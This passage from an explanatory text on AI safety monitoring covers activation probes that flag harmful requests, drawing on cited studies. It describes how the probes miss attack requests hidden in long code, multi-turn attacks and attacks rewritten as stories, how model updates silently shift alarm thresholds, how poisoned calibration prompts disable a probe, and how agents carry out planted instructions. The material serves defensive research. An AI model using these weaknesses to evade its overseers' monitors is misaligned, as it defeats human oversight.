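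$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\sum_i (\ell_i - p_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta\sum_i (\ell_i - p_i)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weights move towards the activations of harmful examples that scored too low and away from those of harmless examples that scored too high.

In an invented example, each token has only two activations. A request for help with an attack averages (2, 1), and a question about defending against one averages (0, 1). Training uses a step size of 1.

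| Steps taken | Weights | Constant | $p$ for the attack | $p$ for the defence question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (1.24, −0.38) | −0.38 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

The first step puts all the weight on the number that differs between the two texts. After the second step, a threshold of 0.5 separates the texts with some margin, and a new request with activations of (1.5, 1) scores 0.75, which sets off the alarm.

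Everything the probe detects depends on the labels. If the person labelling the texts had marked both as harmless, the same activations would have produced a probe that flags neither. Someone must therefore still know what is harmful, even with access to a model's internals. Applying that knowledge just takes less computation, because the model has already computed the activations and the probe only has to take a weighted sum of them.

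Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a fixed model computes its activations from the text it has received. In principle, anyone with all of that text and unlimited ability could therefore predict harm at least as well as a probe that reads the activations. But a probe can be far more practical than a second model reading the text.

### From short inputs to very long ones

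*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the fullest account of probes in a commercial product. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. This is misuse by a person rather than an agent's own mistake, but like agents, the probes must handle input that grows very long as files and tool output accumulate.

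Cybersecurity experts labelled the short training examples, which included harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. The researchers then hid attack requests in software code, making prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. A linear probe that had missed 14% of attacks in short prompts missed 99.13% of those in the long prompts.

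Averaging explains this failure. Suppose the probe raises an alarm when the combined score is above zero. An attack request has ten tokens, of which six in a row score 3 and the other four score −1. Each token of ordinary code scores −1. The table compares three ways of combining the scores.

| Input | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average over 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 1.4, alarm | 3, alarm | 1.4, alarm |
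| Attack and 990 tokens of code | −0.98, none | 3, alarm | 1.4, alarm |
| 1,000 tokens of code, one scoring 3 by chance | −1.00, none | 3, alarm | −0.6, none |

Using the highest token score catches the attack however much code surrounds it, but a single odd token in harmless code also triggers an alarm, and a million tokens give many chances for such a false alarm. In this example, a moving average over a short window catches the attack and avoids the false alarm.

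Kramár and colleagues' best designs follow the same logic. They first pass the activations through a small neural network, then use attention, a learned rule for how much each token counts. A monitor that raises alarms instead of blocking has a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
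| Attention probe over the whole text | 87.9% | 0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe with a moving window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training directly on long inputs also solved the problem, but it required 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The moving window achieved nearly the same result without any long training examples. But the designer must know that long inputs are coming, and the average-based probe gave no sign of the problem. Its false-alarm rate was lower on long inputs than on short ones, which an operator could easily mistake for better performance.

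The moving-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. No design was best on every kind of input.

### Pairing a probe with a prompted classifier

A prompted classifier is a language model instructed to classify a text. It handles unfamiliar input better than a probe does, but running one on every request is expensive. Kramár and colleagues combined the two by using the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sending the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

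Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report a pairing that beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These comparisons use a weighted average error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss, because real attacks are rare. The uncertainty is large, and the researchers drew the cost curves using the test data, so the savings are more convincing than the exact gain in accuracy.

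This arrangement depends on the probe giving intermediate scores when it is wrong. If a long attack scores below the lower limit, the probe passes it and Flash never receives it. A cascade built on the average-based probe could therefore have missed most long attacks, even with an excellent classifier behind it.

### Probes that outlast their model

A probe is fitted to one version of one model. Developers and their customers often change that model, and if nobody retrains the probe, the activations it reads may no longer mean the same thing. Duan (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using two small open models and probes for four properties: harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and requests the model should refuse. The tests covered twelve kinds of update and 2,520 cases.

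Duan measured the change in AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely | 1% to 3% of cases | none |
| Fine-tuning with a small added network (LoRA) | 43% | 14% |
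| The same fine-tuning on a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

Results also varied by property, with AUROC falling by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal data but in only 8% for requests the model should refuse. The refusal probes stayed fairly stable even after a model was fine-tuned on safety data, so a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for that behaviour.

New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, which indicates that the information was still there but in a different direction. Duan's repair runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a test on selected cases, it repaired all 111 that needed it by Duan's criteria. But those criteria concern ranking, and an operator also needs a threshold that still works.

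### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe. They tested 16 updates to public models, two of them on a second dataset, which made 18 cases. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any case, and all 18 would have passed Duan's criteria.

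Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. An update then multiplies every score by 1.2 and adds 0.8. The order of the scores stays the same, and so does AUROC, but any prompt that used to score above 1.28 now exceeds the threshold, which includes about 10% of harmless prompts.

In all ten of these cases, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, because their scores had risen too. One update, Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, had the opposite effect. The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Missing harmful prompts is more dangerous than raising false alarms, and users would not report it, since they would notice only that there were fewer false alarms.

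Shire and Kim's check needs only the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. The operator runs them through the updated model and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores. If these were $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and are $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, the estimated change in the false-alarm rate at threshold $T$ is

$$G = \frac{\bar{\Phi}\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar{\Phi}\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

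where $\bar{\Phi}(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies above $z$. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, $G$ is about 10.

Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the check caught 91.8% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and it cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 1.9%. Counting the stored prompts that exceed the threshold worked about as well as the formula, catching 93.6% and clearing 88.6%.

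Once the operator knows about the shift, they can use the same prompts to set a new threshold. In all nine cases where Shire and Kim tested this, the false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target. The new threshold controls only false alarms. After the worst update, a probe with a new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. An update could also lower the scores of harmful prompts without changing those of harmless ones. The operator would need labelled harmful examples to detect this, because a check on harmless prompts would miss it.

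The stored prompts must also be trustworthy. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, the new threshold rose so far that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Duan's repair for the ranking didn't fix the threshold either. With one common way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate was still too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

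### Moving a probe to another model

Replacing a model with an unrelated one is a more drastic change, since the new network may have a different number of layers and activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the mismatch by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. If $u$ is the list of a model's activations for the text and $v$ is the list for an anchor, the distance is the angle between them:

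$$d(u,v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on these angles in one model can read the angles from another model. The operator has to run the anchors through the new model once but needs no new labels.

On average, a transferred probe kept at least 85% of its advantage over guessing, but the results varied considerably by task. The loss was negligible for recognising correct answers to science questions, while on questions built around common misconceptions AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73, leaving only 58% of the original advantage. In some failures, a probe trained on the new model could still detect the property, so the new model contained the information but represented it differently. Most of these results are AUROCs, which don't test a particular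 threshold, so a transferred probe's threshold still needs to be checked on harmless examples from the new model.

One experiment comes close to detecting a guess before an agent acts on it. Probes read a model's activations while it was still working on a maths problem and predicted whether its answer would be right. After 128 tokens, an anchored probe in the same model had an AUROC of 0.82, which is useful but far from reliable. The labels were easy to get because maths problems have known answers. A similar probe for agents would need many actions labelled by whether the belief behind them was correct, and somebody would have to check what each storage volume held.

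### Alarms in agents

A monitor that checks each step of an agent's task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless step has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, and the steps are independent, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 20-step task has a 64% chance. Gao therefore argues that operators should set thresholds for whole tasks, because a person has to deal with an interrupted task whichever step caused the alarm.

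Gao tested this on AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark. A probe read the activations of a small agent just after it received a planted instruction and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The agent attempted each task ten times. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which at least one attempt went wrong. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% for the two main monitors.

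A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm, because AUROC averages over all comparisons between harmful and harmless tasks, while a strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring harmless ones. If six of 100 harmless tasks score higher than every harmful task and the other 94 score lower, the AUROC is 0.94. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms must be above the sixth-highest harmless score, so the monitor catches none of the harmful tasks.

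The result of zero out of 38 is less conclusive than it sounds because Gao had planned for at least 40 tasks with a harmful attempt and classes the test as too small. The test also used ten attempts at every task, which makes it a stress test rather than normal use. Monitors did much better on two other benchmarks when they combined activations with the visible text. At the 5% setting, they caught 64% of high-stakes inputs on one and 72% of the refusals they had to predict on the other.

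A probe with a high AUROC may also have too little data for setting a threshold. As with the crash-free trials for a shield, 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless tasks, even if none of them triggers a false alarm. Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent. Gao's test on web tasks had only 23, too few even for a 10% limit, which requires 29. The method therefore set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.
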